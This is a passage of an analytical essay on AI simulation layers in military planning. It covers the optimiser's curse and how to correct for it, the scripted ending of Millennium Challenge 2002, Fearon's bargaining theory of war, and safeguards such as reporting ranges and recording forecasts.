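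Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if no single estimate is biased. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85. If the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average, and an analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. The paper originally gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in its simulation. Smith and Winkler fixed the figure in a correction dated February 2007, after a consultant questioned it. Their simulation had only three options and did not model an enemy. Combat models are more complex, so undetected mistakes in them would not be surprising.

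The gap between score and value grows with the number of plans.

| Plans compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 53 |
| 100 | 78 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 59 |

Going from 1,000 plans to 10,000 raises the winning plan's score by about 7 points but improves the actual outcome by little more than 1 point. From the scores, the commander might conclude that the AI was finding much better plans.

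The simulation is still useful, since a plan picked at random would be worth 50. The curse does the most harm when a commander compares the winning plan with an option the simulation didn't score. Suppose her staff know from experience that waiting a day is worth 60. The winning plan appears to be 26 points better than waiting, but is probably about 3 points worse.

### Correcting the scores

A staff can correct for the curse by moving every score towards the average. Each score keeps only a share of its distance from the average. That share is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores, which here is 25/125, or 0.2. With an average of 50, a score of 86 becomes 50 + (0.2 × 36), or about 57.

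If the errors are equally large for every plan, the correction doesn't change the ranking. But simulations predict the results of some plans more accurately than others. Suppose a plan that relies on cyber attack scores 80 with an error of 10, and a plan that relies on moving supplies scores 70 with an error of 5. After the correction, the first keeps a fifth of its lead over the average of 50 and falls to 56. The second keeps half of its lead and falls to 60, so it is the better choice.

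The staff have to know roughly how large the errors are and how much the plans really differ. If they thought the true values had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 5, they would correct 86 only to 68, still 11 points too high. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that a correction of this kind reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. That is encouraging, but measuring the effect of a choice is harder for an army than for a technology company, because an army can't refight a battle with the plan it rejected.

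Running the simulation more often removes only some errors. If the 10 points of error came from chance events within each run, such as whether a particular missile hit, averaging 100 runs would reduce the error to 1 point. The winning plan would then score about 67 and be worth about 66. But if the error came from the model's assumptions, such as forecasters' overrating of Iraq's soldiers before the 1991 Gulf War, every run would repeat it. After a million runs, the winner would still score 86 and be worth 57, even though the runs would give similar results.

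### An enemy who knows the model

An enemy can influence a simulation without breaking into it, because much of the data describes the enemy. It can distort that data by setting out decoy launchers, hiding real ones, or sending false radio traffic.

Choosing from many plans makes this easier, since the enemy needs to make only one bad plan look good. Suppose false data raises the score of a plan worth 40 by 50 points. Its score will average 90, while the best of the other 999 will average 86, so the headquarters will choose the bad plan more often than not. The enemy would have to know roughly which plans the simulation favours, but it might find out by running similar software or from how the headquarters reacted last time.

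An enemy can also do something the model doesn't account for. Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine, did this in Millennium Challenge 2002, a US exercise set in 2007. He commanded the Red force, which played a regional enemy in the Gulf, against an American force called Blue. He describes his methods in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report the Pentagon kept secret until 2024.

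Van Riper knew Blue could intercept electronic communications, so he sent his most sensitive messages by courier. His airfields used flashing lights instead of radio, and his officers could act on broad orders without calling him. The exercise staff used a computer model to work out how Blue's attacks affected Red's communications. They assumed that once Blue destroyed certain parts of the network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. According to Van Riper, they dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings, although Blue's own database already described how Red communicated.

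Van Riper also rehearsed his opening attack in plain view. On 26 July Red flew about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, keeping them over land, and saw no reaction. Blue's analysts had noticed similar training earlier that month and judged it was practice for hitting an important US unit with several weapons at nearly the same time. Red then struck first. Later Van Riper used his chemical weapons as "bait" to draw Blue into fights on bad terms. An allocation layer that put a very high value on destroying one type of weapon could be baited in the same way.

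This is one player's account of an exercise, and the people and models he fooled were not AI agents. It shows that a capable opponent looks for what the other side takes for granted, but it doesn't show how often such an opponent would fool an AI simulation layer.

### Millennium Challenge and its scripted ending

The exercise is better known for what happened after Red's attack. The official report by U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, describes it as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted, with more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations. Congress had required the exercise, and the command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", its concept for winning wars quickly. The exercise cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

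The command's analysis plan, as Van Riper quotes it, defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, but not rejecting it.

Van Riper's attack sank or disabled much of the Blue fleet in the simulation. A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare assessed the damage and counted major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses. The exercise's controllers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper writes that they based their figure on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to carry on.

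The simulation had faults that helped each side. Some of Blue's missiles couldn't shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, a limitation nobody had recognised. But when the naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, the change saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. The simulation also helped Blue by letting its ships fire 117 interceptors at ballistic missiles, although the first 50 of a suitable type weren't due until 2008.

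From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave Red's instructions to the person playing his chief of staff. Controllers told Red's air defences to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes, and planned to turn the radars off if that didn't work. When Blue couldn't gather enough strength to take four disputed islands, the controllers had Red script a surrender on two of them. Blue also failed to find Red's commander in the simulation, so the staff scripted his location each day until Blue's special forces killed him at the planned time.

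A result can be credited to a method that didn't produce it. In one case, Blue's commander praised a planned raid on a terrorist group as proof of the value of "operational net assessment", a database and method for finding an enemy's weak points. Van Riper says that the information behind the raid came from the exercise's controllers, and that they later worked backwards to connect the raid to the database.

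People still disagree about whether this amounted to rigging, which was Van Riper's word. The command acknowledged in its own review that it had limited Red's free play to deliver a Blue win, according to *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* in Task & Purpose. But General Kernan, who led the command, told reporters that the event was "first and foremost" an experiment, according to the blog post *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006). The Defense Science Board (2003), which advises the Pentagon, wrote in its review of the command's work that an experiment "fails only if nothing is learned". Controllers also had practical reasons for the limits, because real troops were waiting to take part in events on fixed dates and there weren't enough staff to run the simulation fully at night.

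Van Riper isn't a neutral witness. He calls his evaluations subjective, and he dated his report 12 August, three days before the exercise's end date in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a Pentagon transcript. But the command wasn't neutral either, since it had a concept to defend. Its 752-page final report called the exercise a "major milestone" and the loss of a carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful", according to The Spokesman-Review.

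Refloating the ships was reasonable because thousands of people still had useful work to do, but it would have been unreasonable to treat the scripted victory as evidence for the concept. Van Riper made this distinction when he warned that assessments based on the simulation's results would differ greatly from those based on the controllers' rulings.

An AI simulation layer would let a staff skew a result with much less effort than ordering the side playing the enemy to switch on its radars, and perhaps without noticing. Suppose a plan's true score is 50, and officers test it under 20 sets of plausible assumptions, each of which independently shifts the score up or down by about 10 points. The highest of the 20 scores will average 69. If the officers report only that score, they will overstate the plan's value by an average of 19 points, even though every number in their briefing comes from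 a genuine run.

### Forecasts and the decision to fight

A government deciding whether to go to war has to compare its best war plan with a settlement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight at all, since war harms both sides and they could in principle agree on the same outcome without fighting.

In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth (0.5 × 100) − 20, or $30, to each. Any division that gives each state more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

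Conflicting forecasts can eliminate these settlements. If each state is certain that it will win, war seems worth $80 to each, and $100 can't be divided so that both get $80. With these costs, no settlement is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 per cent. If each expects to win with a probability of 65 per cent, each wants at least $45 and they can still agree. At 75 per cent, each wants at least $55, and together they want more than the $100 available.

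The optimiser's curse could push two honest staffs over that line. If each side simulates thousands of its own war plans and tells its leaders the highest-scoring plan's estimated chance of victory, both estimates will tend to be too high. Fearon didn't discuss simulations, but he pointed out that a fully rational leader would distrust an estimate made without knowing the rival's secrets. Leaders may be more likely to forget this when they see a precise number from a million simulation runs.

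Fearon's main historical case is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. With Fearon's illustrative costs, war would have seemed worth about $80 to Russia and $30 to Japan, which together is $10 more than the $100 they had to divide. Japan's estimate was better informed because Japan had superior intelligence on Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved.

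A forecast that both sides trusted could have removed this cause of war. If two states accept that their chances are even, each again wants only $30, which leaves $40 to bargain over. Some of the disagreement might not involve secrets. Fearon notes that analysts with the same information can reach different conclusions because war is complex. Rival governments could compare how their models treat terrain or supply, for example, without revealing war plans.

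Secrets are harder to deal with. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't simply announce how good its forces were, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and that explaining its plan of attack might have ruined the plan. The problem is worse with cyber weapons. If a hidden flaw in the enemy's network raises a state's chance of victory from 50 to 70 per cent, proving that advantage means revealing the flaw, and the chance goes back to 50 per cent once the enemy fixes it.

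Each side would also have a reason to overstate its strength in the data it gives a shared simulation, since a more favourable forecast would win it a better settlement. States can make their claims more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but Fearon warns that such signals can raise the risk of war. Even a perfect forecast of the fighting leaves out how much a government is willing to suffer. Two states can agree on who would win and still go to war because one misjudged the other's willingness to fight.

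Some wars could happen even if both sides knew everything. Suppose two states, A and B, divide $100 a year for ten years. A war would settle all the remaining years at once and cost each side $200. A has an even chance of winning now, and both know that its chance will be 90 per cent next year. Fighting now is worth (0.5 × 1,000) − 200, or $300, to B. If B waits, the most A can offer it is the first year's $100, because after that B would lose more by fighting than by giving in, and A can take everything. B therefore attacks now. Both would prefer a deal that gave B $40 a year, which would be worth $400 to B and $600 to A, but nobody can make A keep it.

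Fearon calls this a commitment problem. A government could face it if it expected its rival's AI agents to be far stronger within a year. An accurate forecast would make the danger clearer without making the rival's promises any more reliable. A large advantage for whoever strikes first has a similar effect. If attacking first gives either side a 75 per cent chance of winning, each wants $55 to hold back. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself, but thinks it leaves fewer settlements that both sides would accept, which makes it easier for other problems to prevent a deal.

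Later scholars put less weight on information. Powell (2006) argues that explaining war by a lack of information has limits, and that considering commitment problems may help to overcome them. *War Is in the Error Term* accepts Fearon's conditions as necessary for war but not sufficient, and likens explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, better shared forecasts might make wars less frequent, but nobody could identify a particular war that the forecasts had prevented.

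### Safeguards

Reporting ranges is the most direct protection against the optimiser's curse. In the example of 1,000 plans, a staff could replace the top plan's score of 86 with a corrected estimate of 57 and a 95 per cent range of about 48 to 66. The plan in tenth place would typically score 76, which corrects to 55. A commander who sees a gap of 2 points instead of 10 can choose among the top ten for reasons the simulation leaves out, such as which plan is easiest to call off. The mathematics is sound, and the tests at Meta suggest the correction can work on real data. For war plans, the weak point is the estimate of the model's error, which the staff must base on whatever record the model has. A range that covers only the variation between runs will be far too narrow.

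A second model can expose errors that more runs of the first would repeat. If its errors are independent and of the same size, the winning plan's score will average 57 when rescored, and the staff can take the 29-point drop as a warning. If they instead choose the plan with the highest average score across four such models, that plan will be worth about 61. These gains depend on the models being independent, which they are not if they share intelligence reports or the same underlying AI. Replacing the loss equation, or the language model playing the enemy, can reverse a result, which is the best evidence that the test is worth doing.

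Comparing rival models won't reveal false data that all of them use. To guard against such data, a staff can change each important fact that the enemy controls and see whether the ranking of plans changes. If a plan ranks first only because one report places the enemy's launchers in a certain valley, the staff should check the valley. This reasoning is sound, and Millennium Challenge gives it some support, but controlled tests on AI simulation layers would be much stronger evidence.

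A reserve of unassigned instances helps when the forecast is wrong. In the earlier example of 1,400 instances, holding back 140 and dividing the rest in the same proportions lowers the total value by about 5 per cent, from 140 to about 133. If defence then proves useless below a threshold the forecast missed, adding the reserve may be enough to reach it. The case for a reserve rests on calculation and on the old military habit of keeping troops back, and its right size is still a guess. A reserve is also of little use if an enemy surprise takes effect before headquarters can notice it.

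Recording forecasts makes it harder for an institution to adjust them afterwards. Before an exercise or operation, the staff would store the forecast, its assumptions, the number of versions they tried and the result that would count as failure. Someone outside the staff would score it later. This record would have shown whether Blue's database had really led to the raid. In 2003 the Defense Science Board made a related recommendation, that Joint Forces Command become an "aggressive collector" of lessons and data from real operations and exercises, though this is expert advice rather than proof. Forecasting tournaments show that scoring is practical, but mainly for public questions rather than war plans.

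Records also have to reach people who can act on them. Van Riper's report was of little use to outsiders while it was secret, and the National Security Archive says the request to declassify it took eleven years and went through five agencies. A force could instead let the opposing side's commander send an uncensored report to someone above the organisation that ran the exercise, such as a legislative committee with security clearances.

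Before deciding to fight, leaders could ask their staff to estimate the enemy's chance of victory in the enemy's own simulation. If that chance and their own add up to well over 100 per cent, at least one side is wrong, and the staff should explain why the error is the enemy's. Only Fearon's theory and cases like Russia's in 1904 support this check, but it takes almost no effort. Russia's leaders believed that Japan was too weak to dare attack them, so they had a reason to doubt their own forecast when Japan prepared to attack anyway.
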